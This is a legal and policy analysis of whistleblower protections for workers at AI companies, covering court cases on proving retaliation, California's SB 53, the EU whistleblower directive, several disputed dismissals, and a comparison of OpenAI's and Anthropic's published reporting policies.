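Trevor Murray wrote research on securities backed by commercial mortgages for customers of the bank UBS. SEC rules required him to certify that his research was independent. In December 2011 and again in January 2012, he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to support their business strategy. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the supervisor told him not to alienate the desk. The supervisor had recently given Murray a strong review but later recommended removing him from the job. The desk wouldn't take Murray as a transfer, and UBS dismissed him about a month after he told his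 supervisor about the pressure for the second time.

A jury awarded him $903,300 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. UBS argued that he had no evidence of hostility from his supervisor, and in 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that he had to prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024, holding that an employer breaks the law if it treats someone worse because of a report, even if nobody bore a grudge.

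Employment Law Worldview illustrates the point with a kinder motive. If UBS had dismissed Murray because it thought he would be happier in a job that did not require him to certify his reports, his complaint would still have contributed to the dismissal. Managers at AI companies may well act on similar motives. A manager who likes a researcher might take her off a launch because her warnings have made meetings tense, and think he is doing her a favour.

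Murray still has not received the money. UBS had also objected to the jury instructions, an issue the Supreme Court left open. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The Second Circuit held, two to one, that this definition was too broad and threw out the verdict again (*Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC*, 2025).

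They objected to "tended" because jurors might have found for Murray because whistleblowing generally gets people fired, without deciding that it got him fired. They objected to "affect in any way" because a report can affect a dismissal without helping to cause it. For example, a company that has already decided to dismiss someone may, because of that person's report, ask a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit. The report must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal.

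The distinction is logical, but the trial judge's phrase was already in use. Murray cited decisions from ten other federal appeals courts that used it, and the majority replied that none of those courts had considered whether it was suitable for a jury. The jury also found that UBS had failed to prove it would have dismissed Murray anyway. That finding doesn't cure the error, because UBS's failure to prove its defence doesn't prove that the report contributed to the dismissal.

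When Murray went back to the Supreme Court, UBS defended the new ruling in its *Brief in Opposition* (2025). Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (2025) reports that the justices declined to revive the award in November 2025, so UBS owes neither the award nor the $1.77 million in legal bills that came with it. Murray's lawyer said he remained committed to the case, eight years after first trying it. By December 2026, almost 15 years after UBS fired Murray, there was no public report of a retrial.

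S.1792 would use the same two steps as Sarbanes-Oxley, so AI workers would benefit from the 2024 decision. They might also face the narrower reading of 2025, though only courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont have to follow it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, is one of the courts that have used the broader phrase.

The statutes for federal contractors use the burdens of proof from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Under that law, as the Second Circuit noted, a worker can prove that the report was a contributing factor just by showing that the responsible official knew of it and acted within a reasonable time afterwards. An engineer at an AI company with federal contracts may therefore find causation easier to prove under those statutes than under S.1792.

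### *Lawson v. PPG* and California's 90-day presumption

California adopted the contributing-factor test for § 1102.5 in 2003, but some courts kept using an older method from discrimination law. Under that method, the employer only had to state a lawful reason, and the worker then had to prove that the reason was a pretext, meaning a cover for the real one.

Wallen Lawson sold paint for the manufacturer PPG. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint in colours that customers hadn't ordered, so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this twice to the company's ethics hotline. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. PPG later dismissed Lawson, who had missed his sales targets and was on a performance plan. A federal judge ruled for the company because Lawson couldn't show that his poor performance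 was a pretext for dismissing him.

In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test. Even if Lawson's sales were poor, his reports could still have contributed to his dismissal. If they did, PPG had to prove that it would have dismissed him for his sales alone. The court did not decide whether PPG had retaliated. SB 53 sets out nearly the same test in § 1107.1(g), as reproduced by FindLaw, so judges will probably follow *Lawson* when they apply it.

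The word "independent" in both laws could matter as much as the standard of proof. A company might say it dismissed an engineer because her colleagues no longer trusted her. If they stopped trusting her because she reported them, that reason isn't independent of the report.

SB 497, a state law in force since January 2024, helps workers with the first step. It creates a presumption of retaliation, which the employer can rebut, if the employer takes a prohibited action within 90 days of protected activity. The presumption for whistleblowers is in Labor Code § 98.6, which covers conduct protected by § 1102.5 among other provisions. SB 53 contains no such presumption, and its whistleblower rules are in a separate chapter that § 98.6 does not mention. A worker who reports a catastrophic danger but no violation of law may therefore be unable to use the presumption.

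A presumption based on timing will sometimes implicate an innocent employer. Suppose an AI company dismisses 5 percent of its staff each year for reasons unrelated to reports, and 400 of its workers report a concern. About five of them would lose their jobs within 90 days of reporting by coincidence. The company should be able to explain those five cases, but a small firm that keeps poor records might struggle.

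An employer can also avoid the presumption by waiting until the fixed period ends. A worker dismissed on day 91 can still use the timing as evidence, but has to prove the first step without the presumption. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add the same 90-day rule to S.1792. It would help most when the worker has little evidence except the timing and needs to get far enough in the lawsuit to see the company's messages.

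### Early injunctions

Murray's case shows that a good test of causation may do little to help a worker if the courts take more than a decade to reach a final decision. SB 53 lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. Under § 1107.1(h), the employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The judge must also consider whether the treatment would discourage other employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order.

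An order of this kind could restore an engineer's job or her access to a model. It might help someone on a work visa more than any later award would, if the court acted within the 60 days she usually has to find another sponsor. The order can't stop the company from disciplining or dismissing her for conduct unrelated to the claim, so the two sides could end up arguing about causation again, this time over whether the new misconduct is really unrelated.

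California offers similar orders to people who sue under § 1102.5. S.1792 adopts the Labor Department procedure used for Sarbanes-Oxley, in which the department can order reinstatement before any hearing if an investigation finds reasonable cause. This is slightly more than Gitau and colleagues describe, since they say the bill gives relief only once the worker has won. They recommend adding injunctions. A court injunction would be quicker and more certain, because the worker has to wait for the department's investigation and federal judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce the department's preliminary orders.

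### The reversed burden in Europe

Article 21(5) of the EU Whistleblower Directive goes further than any of the American rules. A worker only has to show that she made a report and suffered a detriment. The court must then presume that the detriment was retaliation, and whoever imposed it must prove that it was based on "duly justified grounds".

The presumption has no 90-day limit. In principle, a researcher who reported a breach in 2026 and missed a promotion in 2029 could rely on it, although the company would find it fairly easy to rebut after three years. National law determines how strong the company's evidence has to be, so the same facts could produce different results in two member states.

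The outcome is less clear when the company had mixed reasons. Suppose it dismisses a researcher for poor work that would have justified dismissal, but her report also influenced the manager. The wording of Article 21(5) suggests that the company could win by proving the poor work. Recital 93 suggests that it would lose, because the employer should have to show that the action was "not linked in any way" to the report. Recitals guide interpretation but don't override the articles, so a court could decide either way. American law is more favorable to the employer here, because the company wins if it proves that it would have dismissed her without the report.

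### Four disputed dismissals

Devin Kim, an engineer, sued xAI and its owner SpaceX in California state court on 9 June 2026. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers wrote, gives only his side. It alleges that he warned from December 2024 that xAI was neglecting safety and that its chatbot Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons. According to the complaint, he sent the legal department a written report on racial bias in Grok in August 2025, and his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, received a copy. It says that Kim updated Elon Musk on the project on Friday 12 September, and that Ba dismissed him on Monday 15 September, saying that the project was "not working out". Kim had planned to present the work to xAI's leaders that week.

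If a court accepts those dates, the first step looks manageable. Ba knew about the report, and the report and the meeting with Musk both fell within the 90-day period, which may be one reason Kim also sued under § 98.6. The complaint alleges that Ba had called AI safety "useless" and that he made and withdrew several false accusations in the dismissal meeting. It also alleges that Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, argued with Ba later that night and told Kim that Ba kept changing his reason for the dismissal.

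Kim can testify about the meeting, but he knows about the later argument only from Hendrycks, who would be an important witness. xAI's lawyers could point out that the two men are now colleagues. Kim has become president of the Center for AI Safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), and Hendrycks runs that organisation.

xAI could also argue that it had tolerated Kim's complaints for nine months. It promoted him in December 2024, the month in which he says they began, and let him join the safety team full-time in July 2025. Kim can answer that a written report to the lawyers and a presentation to the leadership were more threatening than earlier conversations.

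The complaint also alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting. Under a but-for test, this could have weakened his case, because a company that wanted to keep the equity might have dismissed him even if he had never mentioned safety. Under the contributing-factor test, he can allege both motives, and xAI would be reluctant to prove that it dismissed him to avoid paying him.

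SB 53 can't help Kim, because his dismissal came more than three months before the law took effect. He therefore has to connect his warnings to violations of other laws, though he needs only reasonable cause, not proof. Some of the connections look weak. For example, he cites a federal ban on teaching people to make explosives and says xAI "knew or had reason to know" that certain users intended violence, but the part of the statute he cites requires actual knowledge. His claim that xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased seems easier to defend.

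The older law, Section 1102.5, suits Kim better than SB 53 would have in one respect. It also forbids an employer to retaliate because it believes that an employee *may* disclose something, and Kim alleges that Ba acted just before a presentation. SB 53 forbids retaliation "for disclosing" and doesn't mention expected disclosures, so an employee dismissed the day before her first report could have trouble showing that it covers her.

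xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment on the lawsuit, Claims Journal reported. No later response or ruling had become public by early December 2026.

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots. In a federal lawsuit filed in California on 21 November 2025, he says the company dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that he told them a robot could fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also says the company "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to investors.

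Figure AI's explanation for dismissing Gruendel seems to have changed. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that, according to Gruendel, the company blamed a "vague" change in business direction when it dismissed him. After he sued, the company said that he had performed poorly and that his allegations were false.

Jurors often treat a change like this as a sign that neither reason is true. But the change can also be innocent, because managers often soften the reason when they dismiss someone and state the real one only when they have to defend the dismissal. Figure AI could overcome the inconsistency if it has appraisals criticising his work from before his warnings. If it first recorded the criticism after he complained, it will struggle to meet the clear and convincing standard that would apply under § 1102.5. No ruling or settlement had become public by early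 December 2026.

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive, in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company says it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. If California law applies and she reported what she reasonably believed was a violation, she would have to prove only that her objections contributed to the dismissal, and the timing might bring her within the 90-day presumption. In that case, Sayidali and colleagues are too pessimistic when they write that almost no one can prove that her dismissal was retaliation. SB 53 was in force when she was dismissed, but concerns about child safety would rarely amount to a catastrophic risk.

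Discrimination is a serious and independent reason to dismiss someone, so OpenAI's explanation is stronger than a vague claim of reorganisation would be. The evidence that would decide the matter is not public. If the male employee complained about her before she objected to the launch, and the investigators did not know about her objections, OpenAI's explanation would be fairly convincing. It would be less convincing if the complaint came afterwards from someone who wanted the launch to go ahead, or if the company had only warned other executives for similar conduct. A court might not need to decide whether she discriminated, because some courts accept an employer's honest belief even if it was mistaken.

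Satrajit Chatterjee, a researcher at Google, disputed a 2021 *Nature* paper in which colleagues reported that an AI system could lay out computer chips better than human engineers. Google declined to publish his team's rebuttal and dismissed him in March 2022. He sued in California, alleging that the company had punished him for objecting to misleading claims about the technology. Google said that it had dismissed him with cause and that it stood by the paper.

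His case raises a difficulty that researchers at AI companies will often face. Because the report criticises other people's work, an employer can say that it objected to the manner of the criticism rather than its content. A court has to separate the two, and can ask whether the company tolerated equally blunt criticism from other researchers and whether anyone complained about his manner before his criticism became inconvenient. If the only evidence of misconduct is that he kept making the same objection, the company's reason isn't independent of the report.

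Sometimes the employer admits that the report caused the treatment. In June 2022 SpaceX dismissed four engineers a day after they circulated an open letter criticising Elon Musk's sexual remarks, and cited their part in "conceiving, writing, and distributing" it, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*. That leaves much less to dispute about causation, though SpaceX can still argue that the law didn't protect the letter. On 10 November 2026 a federal appeals court used a law about sexual harassment to let those four and four colleagues stay in open court despite their arbitration agreements. A safety researcher with the same agreement couldn't use that law for an ordinary safety report, which is a practical reason for the ban on forced arbitration in S.1792.

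### How often workers win

Workers have not commonly won, even under the contributing-factor test. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), law professor Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley claims. Workers won 3.6 percent of cases in the Labor Department's initial investigation and 6.5 percent of appeals. Moberly thought officials had read the law's protections too narrowly and in some cases misapplied them.

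Many workers lost before anyone considered why the employer had acted. Gitau and colleagues cite Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the law to such subsidiaries in 2010, so the early figures may understate a worker's chances today. From 2006 to 2016, the department dismissed 56 percent of cases across many statutes, but that figure doesn't show how many workers failed to prove causation.

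Counts of decisions also miss some of the strongest claims, because an employer with damaging emails has good reason to settle before anyone rules. Even so, someone deciding whether to report shouldn't assume that a lenient legal test makes a win quick or likely. The rates would be more useful if the department published how many claims failed at each step and listed settlements separately. Nobody has published comparable figures for AI workers.

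### Whether a report can shield poor performance

Employers worry that someone who expects to lose their job can make a safety report and become too risky to dismiss. UBS and business groups made a version of this argument to the Supreme Court, warning that employers would be liable for legitimate decisions. The Court replied that the test's second step protects employers, because it depends on what the employer would have done with an otherwise identical employee who had not reported anything. According to Justia's summary, the Court accepted that the test favours workers but said that Congress had chosen it.

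The law also lets an employer go ahead with plans it had already made. In *Breeden*, the Supreme Court rejected Breeden's second claim, that the school district transferred her because she sued. Her supervisor had been considering the transfer before the district learned of the lawsuit, and the Court held that going ahead with it was no evidence of retaliation. Similarly, if an AI company puts an engineer on a performance plan in March and he reports a danger in April, the company can still dismiss him in May for failing the plan. It needs records from March, and it must apply the plan as it would to anyone else.

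The worry is more serious at a young company that keeps few written records. xAI had about thirty employees when Kim joined, according to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, and a firm of that size may have no formal appraisals. Its managers could be right that someone's work is poor and still fail to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Some would keep a weak engineer for months to avoid that risk, and his colleagues would have to do his work.

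A lower standard of proof for the company would shift the risk of losing for lack of evidence to workers, who have even less access to the evidence. The company can write regular appraisals and record its reasons before it knows about any report, which is cheap compared with a lawsuit. A worker can't make the company keep honest records, so it makes sense for the company to lose when its records are too thin to show whether the report caused the treatment, at least for serious treatment such as dismissal.

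Researchers could use the dates of reports and appraisals to test how often reporting protects poor performers. If people report to protect their jobs, reports should become more common just after bad appraisals or at the start of performance plans. That pattern alone wouldn't prove it, because a manager may have written the bad appraisal in response to an earlier conversation about safety. Reviewers who didn't know which workers had reported could grade the workers' output from before the first sign of a dispute. If poor performers who reported kept their jobs much more often than equally poor performers who didn't, that would show that reporting had protected them.

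California's 90-day presumption allows a further test. If dismissals of people who have reported are unusually rare for 90 days and then jump, employers are waiting for the period to end. The jump alone would not show whether they are postponing fair dismissals or retaliation, but the same blind grading could help. If most of the people dismissed just after day 90 had poor records from before they reported, the presumption is mainly delaying fair dismissals. If most had good records, employers are evading it, and a longer period would make more sense than a weaker presumption.

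## Whether AI companies' own policies protect the people who use them

Proving in court that a report led to a dismissal can take years. A company can spare its workers that process by promising not to retaliate and keeping the promise. It can also promise more than the law requires, for example by protecting a contractor in California, or an engineer who warns of a danger too small for SB 53 to cover. But workers are often reporting the same company that made the promise, and most AI companies have not published the wording of their policies.

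### The case for reporting inside the company

A colleague who already knows how a model works can often judge a warning about it faster than a regulator can, and may be able to fix the model the same day. For this reason, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to discuss safety concerns in ordinary meetings. Internal reports also keep trade secrets inside the company.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says that a working official channel gives people less reason to take documents to a journalist. The reporter who wrote it says almost all the whistleblowers he has worked with had already tried and failed to use one.

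The evidence that internal reporting helps companies comes mostly from other industries. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits. In *AI Companies*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who report AI risks, cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS. A third of the companies that had lost money through misconduct said that reports had uncovered more than 80 percent of the loss. EQS sells reporting software, so it has an interest in this result, and accidents prevented by reporting are much harder to count than money lost to fraud.

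### How OpenAI changed its promise

OpenAI published its three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy banned retaliation against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, "even if the concern later turns out to be unsubstantiated", but didn't define good faith. A 13-page replacement, dated 12 January 2026, defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct "may have occurred" or that an AI safety concern "needs to be further addressed", but omits the sentence about unsubstantiated concerns.

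Losing that sentence matters less than the new definition does, because a reasonable belief can still be wrong. Under the 2024 text, someone with a sincere but unreasonable belief could argue that OpenAI had promised to protect them. The biosecurity tester in the earlier example, who misread a set of textbook questions, could have made that argument, but he would not meet the 2026 definition. OpenAI's promise may now be narrower than SB 53's internal channel, which seems to accept any honest report.

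OpenAI also now says it will not protect people who raise concerns they know to be false or misleading. It doesn't set a standard of proof for that accusation or name who decides it. The policy neither protects an honest person with weak grounds nor describes her as acting in bad faith. OpenAI could fix this by restoring the 2024 sentence and promising not to discipline anyone just for being wrong.

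The words "further addressed" in OpenAI's policy raise the same problem as S.1792's "failure to appropriately respond", though to a lesser degree. An engineer who raises a danger for the first time may not know whether anyone is already dealing with it. OpenAI probably didn't intend to exclude her, because elsewhere in the policy it promises to protect good-faith internal discussion and encourages early reports.

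The 2026 definition of retaliation is a clear improvement, because the old text banned harassment and retaliation without explaining what retaliation was. The new definition includes reducing someone's responsibilities, deliberately isolating them, and singling them out for negative treatment. It also covers action meant to discourage a person from raising a concern. This could help an employee who is dismissed the day before she makes her first report, a case SB 53 may not cover.

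OpenAI excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. Managers need to be able to criticise poor work, but a performance plan is also an easy way to punish someone. If "honest" applies only to "feedback", a manager could argue that no performance plan is ever retaliation. Adding "unless the report contributed to it" would remove that argument.

### Safety concerns get a review, not an investigation

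OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from AI safety concerns. For misconduct, which includes violations of law and intentional violations of the company's AI safety policies, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether someone broke a rule. For an AI safety concern, the compliance team consults specialists and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, but OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

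That makes some sense, because two competent researchers can disagree about whether a model is safe without either having broken a rule. But the company may never establish whether the reporter was right about the facts, because the team can close the matter by concluding that the appropriate people made a business decision.

OpenAI's deadlines also differ for misconduct reports and safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the person when the review has ended. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts the deadlines among the main improvements, but they appear only in the misconduct procedure. A follow-up to ask about retaliation 30 to 45 days after a case closes also appears only in that procedure,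 and OpenAI says only that it "may" do this for certain kinds of cases.

Suppose an engineer finds that OpenAI has skipped a containment test required by the Preparedness Framework, its published safety framework. OpenAI lists non-compliance with the framework as a safety concern, so reporting it would lead to a review. But OpenAI treats a breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct only if the breach was intentional, and the engineer may not know whether anyone skipped the test on purpose. She would do better to report a possible violation of SB 53, if she reasonably believes there was one, because a violation of law counts as misconduct whether or not it was intentional.

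OpenAI has weakened its protection for anonymous reporters. In 2024 it forbade staff to try to identify anyone who used its anonymous Integrity Line. The new policy drops that ban, though it says that the company can't use the line's metadata to identify people and will respect their anonymity. The limit on metadata would not have protected the biosecurity tester, whose manager identified him from the content of the report. An appendix for EU staff restricts sharing information that could reveal a reporter's identity, and OpenAI could apply the same rule everywhere.

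OpenAI's policy no longer asks people not to conduct their own review or investigation. That request could have discouraged someone from checking a log that would have made their belief reasonable. People still have to be careful about how they collect evidence, because the policy lists taking company documents outside OpenAI's systems as misconduct unless the law protects it.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

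Anthropic published its RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy in December 2025. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the company's voluntary safety rulebook. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. Employees and board members can use the reporting policy, and apparently so can research partners and outside evaluators.

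At Anthropic, anonymous reports go through NAVEX software to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was co-founder Jared Kaplan. The officer has the authority to act on a report, but he is also responsible for the rules the company is accused of breaking. Reports about the officer himself go to the company's president.

An employee who thinks the RSP itself is too weak has nothing to report under this policy. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI* (2025) contrast rules that protect only reports of company policy breaches with statutes that protect reports of danger. A federal railway law, for instance, protects workers who report a hazardous condition in good faith, even if no one has broken a company rule.

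Anthropic can also change what counts as a breach. In February 2026 it rewrote the RSP and retreated from its earlier commitment to pause development. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has asked it to reverse that change. By 8 July the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). An employee can't report a breach of a commitment the company has removed. Companies have good reasons to update safety rules, but a policy that also protected reports of serious danger would still cover those reports after the rules changed.

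Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its RSP, describes how the company complies with SB 53. According to Anthropic's transparency page in July 2026, the framework covers cyber offence, while the RSP's current thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. The page describes the anonymous channel as specifically for RSP violations, so an engineer worried about a breach of the cyber safeguards may need a different one. SB 53 requires large developers to provide such a channel, but the published RSP policy doesn't set out what protection she would have.

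The table below compares the policies. Entries marked "survey" describe Anthropic's wider whistleblowing policy. They come from answers the company gave the Future of Life Institute shortly before publishing the RSP document.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Violations of law or company policy; other concerns go to the responsible team | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Breaches of the RSP |
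| People | Officers, employees and extended workforce | Anyone providing services to OpenAI; also former staff and others where EU law requires | Employees and board members; apparently research partners and evaluators |
| Belief required | Good faith, undefined | Reasonable belief | Good faith or reasonable cause (survey) |
| Definition of retaliation | None, but harassment named | Adverse action, including isolation and reduced responsibilities | Ban on retaliation for reporting RSP breaches |
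| Unconfirmed reports | Expressly protected | Protected if the belief was reasonable | Protected if they meet the standard above (survey) |
| Knowingly false reports | No separate clause | Not protected | Could not meet the standard above |
| Anonymity | Integrity Line; staff may not seek out the reporter | Integrity Line; no access to identifying metadata | NAVEX software |
| Who investigates | Unnamed "dedicated functions"; legal and HR among the recipients | Compliance and other teams for misconduct; compliance review for safety concerns | Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports; the president if they concern him |
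| Outside reporting | Government agencies | Government agencies and Congress; the public in limited EU cases | Broadly protected (survey) |
| Remedy | "Remedial actions" as appropriate; discipline for the retaliator | Possible discipline for the retaliator | Discipline and a procedure for retaliation claims (survey) |

None of these policies includes a promise to restore the reporter's job, pay or shares. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all had the chance to tell the Institute that their policies set out remedies such as compensation or reinstatement, but none did. Dismissing the manager who retaliated may deter others, but it doesn't restore the reporter's job.

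### What Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft publish

Google's Code of Conduct bans retaliation and covers both employees and the extended workforce. Google presented the code as its public whistleblowing policy, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) concludes that Google DeepMind has no such policy, only the code and several internal documents. Meta's code also bans retaliation and refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, which the Institute couldn't find publicly. xAI keeps its policy private but says employees have protections when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. AIWI reported in January 2026 that none of the three companies had published its whistleblowing policy.

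Microsoft is in neither the Institute's index nor AIWI's comparison of companies. It publishes a general code of conduct that bans retaliation, and its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 lets employees raise concerns about that framework through the company's ordinary reporting channels.

AIWI started a campaign called Publish Your Policies in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories. It rates openness at three levels: admitting that a policy exists, publishing it, and publishing evidence of how it works. Managers may still ignore a published policy, and AIWI agrees that publication doesn't guarantee protection. But if a policy is secret, outsiders can't notice changes such as the removal of a ban on identifying anonymous reporters.

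AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He declined to name the company. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

### Four companies that said yes

In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked whether each company's policy explicitly protects people who report in "good faith" or with "reasonable cause to believe", without requiring certainty. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said yes. The Chinese developer Z.ai skipped the questions about whistleblowing. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the results on 2 December.

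The four companies' answers suggest that none of them protects only confirmed reports. But the question combines honesty and reasonable belief, so a yes doesn't show whether a company protects someone whose belief was honest but unreasonable. Companies could give the same answer and still differ on this point, which is the main disagreement about which reports deserve protection.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored the policies out of ten, using published documents and survey answers. These are some of the scores:

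| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good faith or reasonable cause | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| List of prohibited retaliation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for public disclosure | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Investigation process, average | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Measures of effectiveness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent certification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
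| Overall average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

OpenAI's scores are the easiest to check because its 2024 policy was public, and some are too high. Full marks for good faith required a company to meet a high burden of proof before punishing a false report, but OpenAI's policy had no clause on false reports. Full marks for public disclosure required protection for responsible disclosure to the media. OpenAI had chosen the survey's broadest answer on outside reporting, but its accompanying note and the policy mentioned only government agencies. The Institute seems to have accepted the survey answer.

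The high scores for Google and Anthropic call for similar caution because they depend partly on unpublished documents. The low scores are a little more informative, since companies had a reason to claim any credit they could, but a zero may only mean that a company disclosed nothing. xAI's answers are particularly odd because it said its policy protected people who report in good faith but listed only violations of law as covered subjects.

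By the next index, in July 2026, Meta had answered the survey and xAI had not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) calls Meta's policy scores "reasonable", but says the company undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and otherwise suppressing dissent.

The best-known dispute concerns Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook (now Meta) who wrote a critical book about the company. According to the Future of Life Institute, a British member of parliament said Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order not to disparage Meta. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily. A researcher at Meta could reasonably take the case as a sign of how the company treats public criticism, although the book wasn't an AI safety report.

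### Whether a court would enforce the promise

The law already requires much of what AI companies promise in their policies, so the promise matters most to people whom no statute protects. To enforce it, they would need a court to treat the policy as a contract.

AIWI argues that an internal policy creates no enforceable rights unless the company clearly states that it does and doesn't contradict this in the employment contract. American technology companies' contracts commonly state that employment is at will, which lets a company argue that it never gave up its power to dismiss people for any lawful reason. AIWI found no wording in OpenAI's 2026 policy that makes its protections binding beyond what statutes require.

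An employee may be able to enforce a company's anti-retaliation policy as a contract. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that written personnel policies can become part of an employment contract, and that a general at-will disclaimer in a handbook doesn't always prevent this. But it also noted that most courts won't let an implied promise override an at-will agreement that the employee has signed. An employee who signed one could answer that the policy and the agreement are compatible, since a company can keep the power to dismiss people for almost any reason while promising not to dismiss them for reporting safety concerns. Nobody has tested that argument on an AI company's policy, so relying on it without legal advice would be risky.

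The company could settle the question by adding a sentence to its policy that lets anyone covered enforce it in court. AIWI asks for such a statement as part of a properly published policy. A company that means to keep its promise has little reason to refuse, though its lawyers would worry about claims from people it had dismissed for other reasons.

Critics also object to company lawyers receiving the reports, because those lawyers have a duty to protect the company and may later defend it against the person who reported. This was a central criticism AIWI made of OpenAI's 2024 policy. The 2026 version gives the compliance team the coordinating role, which AIWI welcomes, but doesn't explain how independent that team is from the legal department or executives. It also leaves OpenAI free to claim attorney-client privilege over discussions of a report, which could keep useful evidence from someone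 who reports a concern and later sues.

AIWI found that OpenAI's revised policy at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI still calls it the most comprehensive policy any frontier AI company has published. Among other gaps, the policy offers no appeal to reporters who disagree with the outcome, and it omits several duties in SB 53, such as giving the reporter monthly updates. OpenAI may perform those duties anyway, but an employee wouldn't learn about them from the policy.

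A general ban on retaliation may do little to protect an employee whose report embarrasses the company. The Chinese company Alibaba bans retaliation in its code of ethics. In August 2021, according to the Future of Life Institute, an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba dismissed the manager, but in November it also dismissed the employee for "spreading false information" and damaging its reputation. The company could argue that the code protected reports to its compliance officer rather than public accusations, but that would do little to help someone who had already complained internally.

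### What insiders expect

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies, and reports that many did not know of their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal whistleblowing.

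These statements don't show how common such fears are, because AIWI's campaign page doesn't give the number of respondents and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblower group. The statements do match the older surveys of other workplaces, in which exclusion was more common than demotion.

Fear of retaliation can do harm even if it is mistaken. An engineer who expects to lose her best project may say nothing, and the company will never learn that its reporting channel failed. OpenAI's policy addresses this fear directly by listing isolation as a form of retaliation, but that helps only people who have read the policy and believe it.

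### Two misleading percentages

AIWI and other advocates often cite two figures about internal reporting. In December 2025 AIWI wrote that 75 percent of successful whistleblowers at the SEC had first reported internally, and that internal reporters accounted for 95 percent of documented retaliation cases. These figures seem to show that most whistleblowers report inside their company first, and that most retaliation is against people who report internally.

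The first figure, 75 percent, comes from the SEC whistleblower programme's annual report to Congress for 2021. It covers only people who received awards, which the SEC pays when information leads to a successful enforcement action with large penalties. It leaves out people who reported internally, lost their jobs and gave up. It also normally leaves out people whose companies fixed the problem after an internal report, because they had no reason to go to the SEC. The figure therefore does not show how often internal reporting works or how often it leads to retaliation.

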